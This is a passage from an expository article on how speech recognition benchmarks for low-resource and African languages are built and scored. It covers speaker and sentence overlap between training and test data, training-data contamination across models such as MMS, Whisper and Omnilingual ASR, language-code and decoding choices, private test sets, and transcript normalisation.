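- Swahili has no speaker labels and Language H has only one speaker, so there they held out one recording session at a time.
- They made random splits with about 80% of the audio for training, as many times as there were speakers or sessions.
- Six splits put the extreme recordings in the test: the longest, the highest-pitched, the loudest, those with the most words, those with the most different words, and those whose wording a language model found least predictable.
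- An adversarial split, repeated five times, made the words in the test as different as possible from those in training.

These are the word error rates for held-out speakers or sessions and for random splits. The spread is the difference in points between the highest and lowest result.

| Dataset | Held out in turn | Average WER | Spread | Average WER, random splits | Spread, random splits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
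| Fongbe | 27 speakers | 32.55% | 54.74 | 31.99% | 4.90 |
| Wolof | 18 speakers | 28.91% | 19.74 | 28.43% | 1.20 |
| Iban | 23 speakers | 16.92% | 12.71 | 14.35% | 2.19 |
| Swahili | 36 sessions | 26.31% | 17.59 | 25.83% | 2.09 |
| Language H, verified | 17 sessions | 55.73% | 31.82 | 55.27% | 5.44 |
| Language H, rougher | 34 sessions | 51.65% | 25.25 | 52.85% | 4.63 |

Two teams who each tested on a single Fongbe speaker could report error rates more than 50 points apart, even with the same method and nearly the same training data. In Language H, the error rate varied by more than 25 points between sessions with the same speaker, so differences between speakers can't be the only cause. The amount of audio per speaker doesn't explain much of the variation, since it was related to the error rate in Iban but not in Fongbe or Wolof.

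The average results for held-out speakers and random splits are mostly close, and the result from any one random split is close to both. Liu and colleagues conclude that a single random split is usually enough to estimate how well a method works on a small corpus, but a single held-out speaker is not. They still recommend evaluating on several kinds of split. For splits by speaker, they advise cross-validation, holding out different speakers in turn and averaging the results.

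The harder splits had less effect than one might expect. The adversarial split gave slightly lower error rates than random splits in Wolof and Iban. However, testing on the least predictable wording raised the WER by 12 to 21 points in every language except Language H. Liu and colleagues describe most of the other results as comparable with random splits, but this understates the difference for Fongbe, where every harder split had a higher WER than any of the 27 random splits.

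### New speakers or familiar ones

The Fongbe result is a strong argument against testing on one person, but a weaker one against speaker-disjoint splits in general. The random test sets had a fifth of the audio, about as much as five speakers recorded. The standard deviation between single Fongbe speakers was 12.99 points, so for groups of five it would be roughly 12.99/√5, or 5.8 points. This is still much more than the 1.05 points for random splits, but less than half the variation between single speakers.

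For Iban, however, the averages did not agree. The average for held-out speakers was 2.57 points higher than the average for random splits, and higher than the result for any individual random split. The random test was probably easier because it included speakers who were also in the training data.

The recogniser that Liu and colleagues used may also have limited the advantage of familiar voices. For the three languages with several labelled speakers, they adjusted the audio features separately for each speaker, which removes some of the differences between voices. The language model was separate and didn't include the training transcripts. Newer models such as Whisper learn from audio and text together, so it's unclear whether random and speaker-disjoint splits would give such similar results for them.

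The better split depends on how the recogniser will be used. Almost every user of a public dictation app is a new speaker, so the developer needs a speaker-disjoint test. A linguist who has transcribed seven hours of an elder's stories and wants help with the rest needs to know how well the model works on the same voice, and can measure this by holding out whole sessions.

Sullivan, Shibano and Abdul-Mageed (2022), in *Improving Automatic Speech Recognition for Non-Native English with Transfer Learning*, built a series of splits for different questions. Their main corpus has 24 speakers of English with six different first languages, and the three splits that cover all the accents work like this:

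| Test speakers | What the score measures |
|---|---|
| Also in the training data | Accuracy on new sentences from familiar speakers |
| New, but with accents from the training data | Accuracy on new speakers with a familiar accent |
| New, with an accent that is not in the training data | Accuracy on an unfamiliar accent |

Two more splits train on a single accent. A low-resource corpus often has too few speakers for all of these splits. But a builder who only tests finished models can test them on every speaker without retraining and report how much the results vary between speakers, provided that none of the models were trained on the corpus.

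### The same sentence in training and test

A speaker-disjoint split can still have sentence overlap, with different people reading the same sentence in the training and test data. A model can then learn the sentence from one voice and recognise it from a few sounds in another. In the corpus that Sullivan and colleagues used, everyone read the same 1,132 prompts, so if they had separated only the speakers, every test sentence would also have been in the training data. They kept the training and test sentences separate in all five of their splits.

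Separating both speakers and sentences means discarding many recordings when everyone reads the same list. If a builder reserves a fifth of the speakers and a fifth of the sentences for testing, only 4% of the recordings combine a test speaker with a test sentence, and 64% combine a training speaker with a training sentence. The remaining 32% must be discarded because they combine a speaker from one set with a sentence from the other.

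*OkwuGbé* (2021) describes a corpus of Fon (another name for Fongbe) with more than 10,000 recordings of only about 1,500 phrases, or around seven recordings per phrase. With a random split, nearly every phrase in the test data would also appear in the training data. Liu and colleagues probably used the same corpus for Fongbe. If so, the speaker they held out for testing mostly said phrases that were also in the training data.

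Amirivojdan and colleagues measured the effect of sentence overlap in Neyshekar. Each of its 190 contributors is in only one part, but 63.8% of the test recordings repeat a sentence from training. They scored the other 777 test recordings separately. These are the word error rates for the small version of Whisper:

| Training | Full test | Unseen sentences only |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 62.67% | 57.73% |
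| 32 hours of Common Voice | 27.02% | 24.96% |
| 32 hours of Neyshekar | 17.56% | 15.85% |
| All suitable Neyshekar training data, 91.5 hours | 11.69% | 10.66% |

The unseen sentences have a lower error rate in every row, including the first, so they must be easier. If the model had memorised sentences from Neyshekar, this gap should have shrunk after training on that corpus. The gap stayed at 8 to 10% of the error rate throughout, so the overlap seems to have done little harm. One likely reason is that Neyshekar has 34,541 different sentences, each read only 1.8 times on average, which leaves little repetition to learn from.

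Models can also learn test sentences from text. *Whisper-LM* (2025), which adds language models to Whisper, reports that for most languages over 75% of the Common Voice sentences checked were also in the text used to build its simpler language models. This is partly because some Common Voice prompts come from Wikipedia. The overlap was lower for Catalan, for which organisers got new sentences from authors and publishers. Common Voice's official split therefore can't guarantee that a test sentence is new to a system with a language model.

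### The Financial Speech results

Sentence overlap might explain some of the lowest error rates in SimbaBench. On Ga, a language of Ghana, MMS has a WER of 139.31%, while Simba-S, a version of SeamlessM4T that Elmadany and colleagues fine-tuned on African languages, has a WER of 9.67%. Both scores are on the Financial Speech corpus, which contains phrases about banking and payments in Ga, Fante and two varieties of Twi.

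Much of the difference is because MMS doesn't support Ga for speech recognition, while Simba-S trained on Ga recordings from this corpus. But an error rate of 9.67% is surprisingly low after five hours of training in a new language. Simba-S has its three lowest error rates, out of the 56 test sets in SimbaBench, on the Financial Speech sets for Asante Twi, Fante and Ga. It does better on these languages than on Afrikaans, even though SeamlessM4T supports Afrikaans and none of the other three.

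About 200 people per language each read around 130 sentences, which makes roughly 26,000 recordings. Elmadany and colleagues don't report how many of the sentences are different, and this matters a great deal. If the five training hours are a random sample of the 41 hours of Ga, and all sentences are equally common, the overlap would be:

| Different sentences in the corpus | Readings of each | Test recordings whose sentence is also in training |
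|---|---|---|
| 130 | 200 | practically all |
| 1,000 | 26 | 96% |
| 5,000 | about 5 | 42% |
| 26,000 | 1 | none |

Indirect evidence suggests that Financial Speech contains repeated sentences. Acquaye and colleagues took their Ga, Twi and Fante audio from this corpus and had native speakers translate short segments into English. Of the 639 Ga translations in their test data, only 465 are distinct, so 27.2% are repeats. The figure is 38.4% for Fante, but only 1.5% for Ewe, which comes from another corpus. Different Ga phrases can have the same translation, so these percentages don't measure how many sentences are repeated. The preview of *Akuapem Multispeaker Audio Transcribed*, a third party's copy of one of the Twi parts, also shows the same short phrases several times.

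The Financial Speech corpus also seems to be easy for other models trained on it. *Benchmarking Akan ASR Models Across Domain-Specific Datasets* (Mensah, Wiafe and colleagues, 2025) compares models for Akan, the language that includes Twi and Fante. A model trained on Financial Speech had a reported WER of about 7% on that corpus, while three models trained on 100 hours of spoken picture descriptions had WERs between 27% and 31% on their own corpus.

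This doesn't prove that sentence overlap caused the low scores. Short phrases on one topic are easy to learn even if no sentence repeats, and the test set may share speakers with the training data. Any of these three explanations would fit the gap between Simba-S's WER of 62.68% on Twi from Common Voice and its WERs of 7.06% and 13.29% on the two Twi sets in Financial Speech. It's also unclear how Elmadany and colleagues split the corpus. Mensah and colleagues write that they kept the original splits of all their corpora, so Financial Speech may have an official split. In that case, the 90–10 rule wouldn't apply.

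Sentence overlap is therefore a plausible explanation. Anyone with the transcripts and the SimbaBench file lists could test it by separately scoring the Ga recordings whose sentences aren't in the training data. If Simba-S stays near 10% on those recordings, overlap isn't the explanation.

### Checks before publishing a split

A builder can run most of these checks with a short script:

- **Speakers.** Look for speaker identifiers that appear in more than one part, and count the speakers in the test data. Publish an anonymous identifier for every recording, as Amirivojdan and colleagues do, so that others can repeat the check. If a corpus has no speaker labels, keep whole sessions or source files together. Acquaye and colleagues split by audio file, which keeps segments of one recording together but doesn't guarantee new speakers.
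- **Sentences.** Remove punctuation and capital letters from the transcripts, then calculate the share of test recordings whose sentence also occurs in training. If it's high and separating the sentences would cost too much data, mark the unseen ones and report a second score for them.
- **Duplicate audio.** Convert all files to the same format and compare their checksums, which are short codes computed from the contents. This finds exact copies under different names. Compressed or trimmed copies have different checksums, so also listen to pairs with the same transcript and nearly the same length. Merged corpora need this check most, and so do different releases of Common Voice, because a recording can move from training to test between releases.
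- **Duration per language.** Add up the hours, recordings and speakers in each part after all filtering. This would reveal a test set of 21 recordings, or a language that can't fill its five-hour quota.

The published file list should include the corpus version and each file's checksum. If a later correction removes or replaces recordings, the list needs a new version number, because scores from before and after the change come from different tests.

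## Comparing models with different training data and settings

A train-test split keeps test recordings out of the training data only if developers follow it. In a benchmark of models from many developers, some models were trained on the corpora that supply the test recordings, while others were trained without those corpora or even without any data in the language. A lower error rate can therefore come from a better model or from more training on similar recordings.

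### Four degrees of exposure

| Exposure | What the model trained on | What its score measures |
|---|---|---|
| New language | No speech in the test language | How it copes with a language it has never met |
| New corpus | Speech in the language, but from other corpora | What users can expect on their own recordings |
| Familiar corpus | The training part of the test corpus | How well it learned this type of recording |
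| Seen test | The test recordings themselves | Partly memory |

Two models' scores on a corpus are easiest to compare when both models trained on it or neither did. If neither did, the result helps someone choose a model to use as it is. If both did, the result shows which one learned more from the corpus. When only one of them did, the gap in scores reflects both the quality of the models and the benefit of the extra training. The comparison can still answer a practical question, such as whether fine-tuning is worth the effort. A model that trained on the test recordings doesn't belong in the ranking.

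The meaning of "zero-shot" varies between papers. Elmadany and colleagues use it for languages that a model doesn't support. *WaxalNet* uses it for models not trained on WAXAL, its corpus of spontaneous speech in 19 African languages, but acknowledges that Omnilingual ASR had already been trained on all 19 languages.

A model may also have been trained on only the audio or only the text of a test set. Many models first learn from untranscribed audio, which may include test recordings. A model that includes a large language model may have been trained on the test sentences as text, and Muchai and colleagues mention this as a possible reason for the low error rates of such models.

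Fine-tuning a model on some languages can also make it worse at others it already supported. *WaxalNet* fine-tuned a small Omnilingual model on 18 languages and tested it on one that was left out, repeating this for seven omitted languages. WER on the omitted language rose by 6 to 47 points, with the largest increase for Malagasy, from 28.5% to 75.5%. The original developer's list of supported languages is therefore a poor guide to what a fine-tuned version can do.

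### What training on the corpus is worth

Keren and colleagues measured the advantage of a familiar corpus by leaving one out. They trained versions of a CTC model with 1 billion parameters on different data and compared their CERs on development recordings:

| Test corpus | Trained on all corpora | Trained on all but the test corpus | Trained on MMS-Lab only |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLS | 3.27% | 4.30% | 6.34% |
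| FLEURS | 11.95% | 20.95% | 35.72% |
| Common Voice 22 | 19.57% | 33.46% | 43.35% |

Leaving FLEURS out of the training data raised the error rate on FLEURS by 75%, and leaving out Common Voice had a similar effect. According to Keren and colleagues, MMS-Lab alone covers all the languages in these three corpora, so even the models in the last column had trained on every language. Some of the rise probably comes from less data per language rather than from unfamiliar recordings. Either way, training on FLEURS gives a model a large advantage on FLEURS.

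The advantage can decide which of two models looks better. On the seven languages from the forgetting experiment, fine-tuning the small Omnilingual model on WAXAL recordings of the language itself cut its average WER on WAXAL from 58.3% to 30.7%. On six languages in FLEURS, fine-tuning on WAXAL raised the same model's WER from 36.7% to 42.0%. *WaxalNet* suggests that the original model may have trained on FLEURS, and Keren and colleagues list FLEURS among their training corpora. Each version had the lower WER on the corpus it had trained on more recently or more heavily.

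### The Simba models and their baselines

Simba-S is one of five models that Elmadany and colleagues fine-tuned on SimbaBench's own corpora, with five hours of speech per language. They ran the baselines as released. These are the average WERs for three of the models before and after:

| Original model | As released | Fine-tuned (Simba) |
|---|---|---|
| MMS | 75.90% | 48.11% |
| SeamlessM4T | 146.69% | 41.65% |
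| Whisper large v3 | 611.91% | 60.56% |

Each row shows what the extra training achieved, but not whether the Simba version would do better on a corpus that is new to both versions. The right-hand column is the fairest guide to which model to fine-tune, because all the Simba models had the same extra data. MMS was the best model as released, by a wide margin, but SeamlessM4T was the best after fine-tuning.

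The paper reports that the Simba models improved on the baselines on every test set, but its full results show exceptions. On eight Common Voice sets (Basaa, Dyula, Hausa, Igbo, Kabyle, Kinyarwanda, Luganda and Swahili), MMS or SeamlessM4T had a lower WER than all five Simba models. This didn't happen on any other corpus. One likely reason is that the baselines, even as released, had already been exposed to Common Voice. Meta used Common Voice audio to pre-train MMS. On Kinyarwanda, fine-tuning MMS raised its WER from 34.22% to 38.59%.

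### Omnilingual ASR against Whisper and MMS

Keren and colleagues trained Omnilingual ASR on the training parts of FLEURS, Common Voice and MLS, then compared it with Whisper on all three. Whisper was trained on web audio, and it's unclear how much of these corpora that audio included. On the languages that Whisper supports, the largest Omnilingual model had an average CER of 5.6% on FLEURS, compared with 22.6% for Whisper large v3. On Common Voice, the rates were 6.4% and 55.6%.

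The leave-one-out experiment roughly indicates how much of this lead comes from familiarity with the corpora. If the Omnilingual model hadn't trained on FLEURS and its error rate rose by the same 75%, the rate would be 5.6 × 1.75 = 9.8%. The same calculation for Common Voice gives about 11%. Both are still far below Whisper's rates, so familiarity can't explain most of the difference in the averages. However, the correction comes from a smaller model with a different design, and narrow leads in individual languages could easily disappear. The other headline result, a win over Whisper in 65 of 81 FLEURS languages, is therefore less secure.

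The comparison with MMS is better matched, because all the models had trained on the test corpora. It includes MMS models that Meta fine-tuned only on the corpus in question, and one that Meta fine-tuned on all of its 45,000 hours of transcribed speech:

| Model | FLEURS (CER) | MLS (WER) |
|---|---|---|
| MMS, fine-tuned on the test corpus only | 6.4% | 8.7% |
| MMS, fine-tuned on many corpora | 6.3% | 9.0% |
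| Omnilingual ASR, 7B LLM version | 6.2% | 8.0% |

A model that specialises in one corpus ought to have an advantage there, so it's to Omnilingual ASR's credit that it beats the specialists. The MMS scores also include help from an external language model, and the Omnilingual scores in the table don't. But on FLEURS the lead is tiny for a model about eight times the size with far more training data. (The paper gives a total of 120,710 hours of transcribed speech, although the rows of its table add up to 177,700.)

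Keren and colleagues also ran a more controlled test, in which they fine-tuned speech encoders from MMS and Omnilingual ASR, both with about 1 billion parameters, on the same transcribed speech. The Omnilingual ASR encoder had a CER of 8.9% on FLEURS, against 10.2% for the MMS encoder. On Common Voice the gap was smaller, with 16.5% against 16.8%. The Omnilingual ASR encoder with 7 billion parameters reached 7.5% on FLEURS, so size accounts for a good part of Omnilingual ASR's strength there.

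### PazaBench and NaijaVoices

Omnilingual ASR leads PazaBench, and the model's training sources include all six of the benchmark's corpora. Keren and colleagues name FLEURS, ALFFA, NaijaVoices and Common Voice, and they also used data from the African Next Voices project, which produced the Kenyan and South African corpora. They used the Common Voice release just before the one in PazaBench, so the model may have trained on any recordings that were moved into the test set between the two releases.

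For corpora with an official split, Omnilingual ASR was most likely trained on other recordings from the corpus but not on the test set. NaijaVoices is more worrying, because Muchai and colleagues drew their own test sample and Keren and colleagues don't describe holding out any of the corpus. If Meta trained on all of NaijaVoices, the training data included all 57,529 of PazaBench's test recordings from it. If Meta held out a random 10%, the training data still included about 51,800 of them. Nobody outside Meta can rule out this overlap without a list of the training files.

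This is a bigger concern for PazaBench's Hausa, Igbo and Yoruba results than for its overall ranking. The leaderboard's main figure is a median over 60 dataset-language pairs. NaijaVoices supplies 29% of the recordings but only three of those pairs, so its scores can't move the median much.

Muchai and colleagues warn that their test data may overlap with the models' training data, and recommend reading the results as relative comparisons rather than absolute estimates. This advice seems wrong to me. Relative comparisons would hold if every model had the same overlap, but MMS, Whisper and Omnilingual ASR had very different training data, so any overlap would distort their relative positions as well.

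The same problem affects PazaBench's comparison of model designs. Across all 52 models, encoder-only models (such as CTC models) and those built on large language models (LLMs) had similar CERs. When Muchai and colleagues removed 19 models that they class as English-only, the encoder-only group had clearly lower CERs. But the six encoder-only models that remained were all versions of MMS and Omnilingual ASR, which cover many African languages, while the LLM-based group still included models that cover few or none. Within the Omnilingual family, where the training data is the same, the LLM version beat the CTC version at every size, for example by 9% to 11% with the largest encoder.

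*WaxalNet* found the same kind of reversal in a more careful experiment. After fine-tuning on WAXAL, the small version of Whisper was significantly better than a small MMS model on four of five Afro-Asiatic languages, and MMS was significantly better on five of six Bantu languages. *WaxalNet* also fine-tuned two Omnilingual models that shared a pre-trained encoder but had different decoders. The LLM decoder had the lower WER on 18 of the 19 languages, in both families, so the earlier reversal more likely came from pre-training than from Whisper's design suiting one family and CTC the other. This comparison isn't perfectly controlled either, since the LLM decoder adds 1.3 billion parameters.

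### Equal hours for every model

To find out which model learns best, a benchmark builder can fine-tune all of them on the same recordings. Nahabwe, Kagumire and colleagues did this for 13 languages in *Benchmarking Automatic Speech Recognition Models for African Languages* (2025). They compared the small version of Whisper, MMS, and two models pretrained only on untranscribed audio (Meta's XLS-R and W2v-BERT 2.0). For each language they trained on 1, 5, 10, 20, 50, 100 and 200 hours, as far as the data allowed, and on 400 hours for Swahili. Each language's test set stayed the same throughout.

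The first four rows below show averages of the published WERs over the 12 languages for which all four models have results. The last row covers only the seven languages with 100 hours of data, so it isn't directly comparable with the others.

| Hours per language | XLS-R | W2v-BERT | Whisper small | MMS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77.3% | 43.3% | 56.5% | 57.3% |
| 5 | 45.3% | 34.0% | 39.7% | 34.6% |
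| 10 | 35.8% | 30.8% | 35.4% | 30.0% |
| 20 | 27.4% | 27.7% | 29.5% | 26.0% |
| 100 (seven languages) | 30.4% | 30.2% | 30.1% | 31.2% |

With one hour of speech, the choice of model makes a difference of 34 points. With 20 hours the averages are within four points of each other, and with 100 hours they are nearly the same. Comparing the models at only one of these amounts would be misleading, because XLS-R performs very poorly with one hour but is competitive with 100.

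Results still differ a great deal between individual languages. With 200 hours of Luganda, Whisper had a WER of 20.45% and the other three models scored between 39% and 43%. With 400 hours of Swahili, XLS-R was best at 11.36% and MMS was worst at 20.88%.

Models fine-tuned on the same number of hours can still differ in their earlier training data. Nahabwe and colleagues left XLS-R and W2v-BERT out of the Kinyarwanda comparison because both had already been pre-trained on the Common Voice recordings. They kept MMS, although they report that its pre-training included 2,000 hours of Kinyarwanda from Common Voice. After one hour of fine-tuning, MMS had a WER of 42.46% on Kinyarwanda, compared with 100% for Whisper. The version of MMS they used had also been trained to transcribe speech in more than 1,000 languages before this fine-tuning.

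The training recipe also affects results. *WaxalNet* reports that the small version of Whisper, fine-tuned on Ewe recordings from WAXAL, had a WER of 78.5% with one recipe and 32.9% with another. Nahabwe and colleagues tuned the learning rate for each language, which reduces the risk that an unsuitable recipe makes a model look worse than it is. Some of their results are still erratic. Whisper's WER on Shona rose from 26.75% to 30.92% when the training data doubled from 50 to 100 hours, so a gap of a few points between two models in one language is weak evidence that one is better.

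### Giving or withholding the language code

Even with the training settled, the way a benchmark runs a model can change its score. One of the biggest choices is whether to tell the model which language it's about to hear. Keren and colleagues tested this by training versions of their LLM model that received the code for language and script with none, some or all of the training samples. These are some of the resulting CERs:

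| Code given in training | Code given in the test | FLEURS | Common Voice | MLS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | No | 7.9% | 11.3% | 2.6% |
| Half the time | No | 7.5% | 11.8% | 2.6% |
| Half the time | Yes | 7.1% | 7.9% | 2.6% |
| Always | No | 34.7% | 45.1% | 3.1% |
| Always | Yes | 6.9% | 6.9% | 2.6% |

One model was given the language code half the time in training. Supplying the code in testing cut its CER on Common Voice by a third but made no difference on MLS, which has only eight well-resourced European languages. Most of the gain came from recordings that the model would otherwise have transcribed in the wrong language or script. The model that always had the code in training performed very badly without it, so testing it that way would be a poor measure of its ability to recognise speech.

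The language code also helps explain the gap between the two Omnilingual designs. In the comparison with Whisper, the largest LLM version had a CER of 6.4% on Common Voice and the largest CTC version had 13.8%, but only the LLM version received the code. In the experiment above, providing the code lowered the CER by 3.9 points, about half of that gap.

Withholding the language code can seriously harm a fine-tuned model's output. *WaxalNet* trained the small version of Whisper on Luganda, which Whisper doesn't support, without any language code. The model produced long runs of English for 124 of the 638 test recordings.

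There's a good case for supplying a language code, because most users know what language they speak and some models can't run without one. Muchai and colleagues give a code to every model that needs one. But a model that has to identify the language itself has a harder task, so the results table should show which models received a code. For models that can run with or without a code, reporting both scores would be better still.

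### Language models and decoding settings

A recogniser often considers several possible transcripts, and an external language model can help it choose by favouring likely sequences of words. The decoder, the program that makes the choice, typically looks for the text with the highest value of

log P(text | audio) + α log P(text) + β × (number of words)

The recogniser supplies the first term and the language model supplies the second. The weight α sets how much the language model contributes, and β offsets the language model's bias towards short texts.

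Nahabwe and colleagues built language models that predict each word from the previous four, and added them to XLS-R and W2v-BERT but not to the other two. With 100 hours of Luganda, the WERs were:

| Model | Alone | With a language model |
|---|---|---|
| XLS-R | 42.87% | 20.68% |
| W2v-BERT | 41.77% | 18.96% |
| Whisper small | 24.93% | not tested |
| MMS | 47.11% | not tested |

Whisper is far ahead when no model uses an external language model, but third when XLS-R and W2v-BERT use one. Nahabwe and colleagues write that Whisper and MMS don't support external language models. However, Whisper-LM added one to Whisper, and MMS used one in the comparison with Omnilingual ASR.

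Adding a language model can also increase errors. With 100 hours of Bemba training data, it raised XLS-R's WER from 42.48% to 58.50%. Nahabwe and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between the written text and conversational speech. That can't be the whole explanation, because a language model built from the same text lowered W2v-BERT's WER on Bemba from 36.20% to 26.27%. Unsuitable values of the weights α and β could be another cause. For a fair comparison, the builder should tune these weights separately for each model on development data. The text used to build the language model can also affect the comparison. Keren and colleagues used the training transcripts of FLEURS and MLS, which gives the system more exposure to those corpora, although the language model lowered the CER on FLEURS by only 0.1 points.

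Other decoding settings also affect scores. Greedy decoding takes the most probable next piece of text at each step, while beam search keeps several candidates and picks the best at the end. Keren and colleagues used beam search with five candidates for their LLM models. *WaxalNet* ran its fine-tuned Whisper models greedily and without a repetition penalty, to show how they behave naturally. The small version got stuck repeating text on 0.6% of recordings. On one Soga recording, a Whisper model repeated the word "emiti" more than 100 times.

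Rare repetition loops can noticeably raise average WER. Suppose a test has 1,000 recordings of 30 words each, and a model adds 100 words to each of six recordings. Those 600 insertions against 30,000 reference words add 2 points of WER. The small version of Whisper was only 2.1 points behind MMS in WaxalNet's main comparison, so a repetition penalty might have closed much of the gap.

PazaBench runs each model with its default settings, which is easy to reproduce and close to what most users would do. But some developers choose their defaults more carefully than others. Tuning every model would be fairer, but it takes much more work, and benchmark builders may put more effort into the model they know best.

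Some models also can't process every recording. In WaxalNet's tests, Omnilingual ASR couldn't handle clips longer than 40 seconds. WaxalNet removed those clips for every model, along with the few on which any model failed, for a total of 212 out of 39,566 recordings. Removing them only for the models that failed would have given the models slightly different test sets.

### Copying published results

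Google has never released its Universal Speech Model (USM), so Keren and colleagues copied its published scores on FLEURS. The best version of USM had a CER of 6.5%, and the largest Omnilingual model had 6.2%. Keren and colleagues conclude that their model outperforms USM and attribute this largely to the size of their encoder.

A lead of 0.3 points is hard to interpret when two teams did the scoring. They may have treated punctuation, numbers or spacing differently, and only one may have given its model the language code. In Keren and colleagues' experiment, supplying the code changed the CER on FLEURS by 0.4 points, which is more than the lead over USM. Nobody can check whether the lead comes from many languages or just a few, because Google's result is available only as an average.

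Copying a published score saves the work of running the model and may be the only option if the model is closed. The model's developers also probably ran it well, whereas a team that reruns someone else's model might use the wrong language code or an old version and get an unfairly bad score. The safest approach is to rerun whatever is public and mark copied scores clearly. A builder can also rerun a public model whose score appears in the same source as the copied one. If the new score matches the published one, the builder's scoring method is probably close enough to the source's for the copied score to be comparable.

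### Keeping test recordings secret

Keeping test recordings private prevents developers from training on them. The ML-SUPERB 2.0 Challenge does this with a hidden server. Mozilla has held back test data from its collection of spontaneous speech, and in 2026 the Open ASR Leaderboard added private test sets to its public ones.

A private test set protects against contamination, whether deliberate or accidental, and against gradual optimisation for a public test, which can happen even if nobody trains on it. Suppose a team tries ten equally good versions of a model, and each score has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. On average, the version with the lowest error rate will look about 0.8 points better than it is. In practice the effect is usually smaller, because the versions make many of the same mistakes on the same recordings. It can also occur with a hidden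 test set if the server reports a score after every upload, which is a good reason to limit attempts.

Keeping test recordings private doesn't remove a model's advantage if it trained on public data from the same corpus. New recordings from a different source are a better test of how well a model will do on other speech, but they cost more to make.

Outsiders can't inspect a secret test set. Lau and colleagues found the wrong dialects and scripts in FLEURS and Common Voice because they could read the transcripts and listen to the audio. Faults like these could go unnoticed for years in a secret one. Many commercial models also run only on their developers' servers, so testing them gives the company the audio, even if it never sees the transcripts.

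For low-resource languages, keeping a test set secret also withholds scarce data from people who just need a working recogniser and could eventually train on a public set. In Nahabwe and colleagues' experiment, increasing the training speech from five to ten hours lowered the average WER of MMS from 34.6% to 30.0%. A community with ten transcribed hours that keeps five of them secret might miss a similar improvement. A smaller secret set would leave more speech for training, but its scores would be less precise.

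## Preparing transcripts for scoring

Two models can recognise every word of a recording and still produce different texts. Suppose the reference is "Dr. Mensah arrived at 9:30." and a model writes "doctor mensah arrived at nine thirty". Most people would accept this as correct, but a program that compares the raw texts counts three substitutions and one insertion against five reference words, which gives a WER of 80%.

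Text normalisation reduces such errors by rewriting the reference and the hypothesis under the same rules before scoring. It became more important with Whisper. Manohar, Pillai and Sherly (2024) write in *What is lost in Normalization?* that most earlier recognisers learned from transcripts without punctuation or capitals and left them out of their output, while Whisper produces both. Transcript style also varies between corpora. Srivastav and colleagues list audiobook transcripts without punctuation or capitals, and meeting transcripts that have both, along with hesitations such as "um".

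Kuhn and Zimmermann (2026), in *OpenWER*, measured how much the rules for preparing transcripts affect WER on Common Voice recordings in 52 languages. Removing punctuation and ignoring capitals lowered the average WER per recording from 35.2% to about 30%. They also compared three complete sets of rules on the same transcripts. The average WER across languages was 43.4% with the rules of JiWER, a popular scoring library, 39.6% with Whisper's, and 35.7% with their own. In one language, their rules gave a WER 24.8 points lower than Whisper's.

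The lower error rates that Kuhn and Zimmermann present as a strength of their software are an improvement only if the differences it deleted were harmless. A rule that deleted the second half of every word would also lower the error rate.

### What each rule can remove

| Rule | A harmless difference | A difference in meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Unicode form | "é" stored as one character, or as "e" plus an accent | "10²" becomes "102" |
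| Case | "The" and "the" | "US" and "us" |
| Punctuation | "yes, please" and "yes please" | Danish "3,14" becomes "314" |
| Apostrophes | curly and straight apostrophes in "don't" | Hausa "'ya'ya" (children) becomes "yaya" (how) |
| Diacritics and tone marks | Arabic short-vowel marks, which most writers leave out | Yoruba "ọkọ" (husband) and "ọkọ̀" (vehicle) |
| Numbers | "24" and "twenty-four" | "one hundred, two, one, one" becomes "10211" |
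| Spelling variants | "colour" and "color" | Hindi "राज" (rule) and "राज़" (secret), if the dot counts as optional |
| Script | Serbian in Latin and Cyrillic letters | Hindi "कम" (less) and "काम" (work) both become "kam" |

Unicode, the standard for storing text, often allows several encodings of the same letter. One standard form, NFC, joins a letter and its accent where a combined character exists. Another, NFKC, also replaces special characters with ordinary ones, such as "²" with "2". The Open Danish ASR Leaderboard on Hugging Face uses NFKC and reports that it changes almost nothing in Danish transcripts. Its rule for separators inside numbers is riskier. The rule makes "1.234" match "1234", since Danish uses a full stop for thousands, but it also means that a model isn't penalized for dropping the decimal comma from "3,14".

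Even lowercasing depends on the language. Most software turns a capital I into "i", but in Turkish the correct result is "ı", a different letter. Removing punctuation also depends on the language, because apostrophes in Hausa form part of a consonant. PazaBench includes Hausa, and Muchai and colleagues remove punctuation before scoring but don't say whether this includes apostrophes.

Whether to keep tone marks when scoring depends largely on the references. Many people write Yoruba without tone marks, and if the transcribers used them inconsistently, keeping them penalises models for the transcribers' habits. If the references are carefully marked, removing the marks hides real mistakes, so the builder should at least count tone errors separately.

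The rules can also interfere with each other. *The Hidden Cost of Digits* (Kacprzak and Fraś, 2026) gives examples from Whisper's English rules, which remove commas before converting numbers. The reference "One hundred, two, one, one" becomes the single word "10211", while a model's equally correct "100, 2, 1, 1" becomes "100 2 one one". The result is four errors against one reference word, or a WER of 400%. The rules also treat "mm" as a hesitation, so they delete the unit from "0.01 mm". Kacprzak and Fraś avoid the first problem by converting numbers before removing punctuation.

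### How Whisper's rules delete vowels

Whisper has detailed rules for normalizing English transcripts and a basic routine for all other languages. The basic routine converts the text to NFKC and lowercase, replaces every character that Unicode classes as a mark, symbol or punctuation with a space, and merges repeated spaces. This leaves the Finnish "ä" intact, because NFKC stores it as a single character that counts as a letter. In Indic scripts, however, a vowel after a consonant is usually written as a separate sign, which the routine replaces with a space because Unicode classes it as a mark. The same happens to the virama, a sign that removes a consonant's built-in vowel.

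Here is the Hindi word for "example", *udāharaṇ*, before and after:

उदाहरण → उद हरण

The sign for the long *ā* has become a space, which breaks the word in two. This can lower the error rate in two ways. If a model writes the wrong vowel sign, as in "उदीहरण", the raw WER for this one-word reference is 100%. After the routine, both texts become "उद हरण" and the WER is zero. If the model instead gets the last consonant wrong, as in "उदाहरन", the raw WER is again 100%, but after the routine only one of the two fragments is wrong, so the WER is 50%. The routine also merges common words, turning both "में" (in) and "मैं" (I) into "म".

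Manohar and colleagues scored the small version of Whisper on FLEURS with and without the routine. They then did the same for versions that others had fine-tuned on each language. These are the reductions in WER, in percentage points:

| Language | Original model | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Finnish | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| English | 5.1 | 4.5 |
| Hindi | 21.9 | 10.7 |
| Tamil | 41.5 | 21.3 |
| Malayalam | 152.2 | 34.1 |

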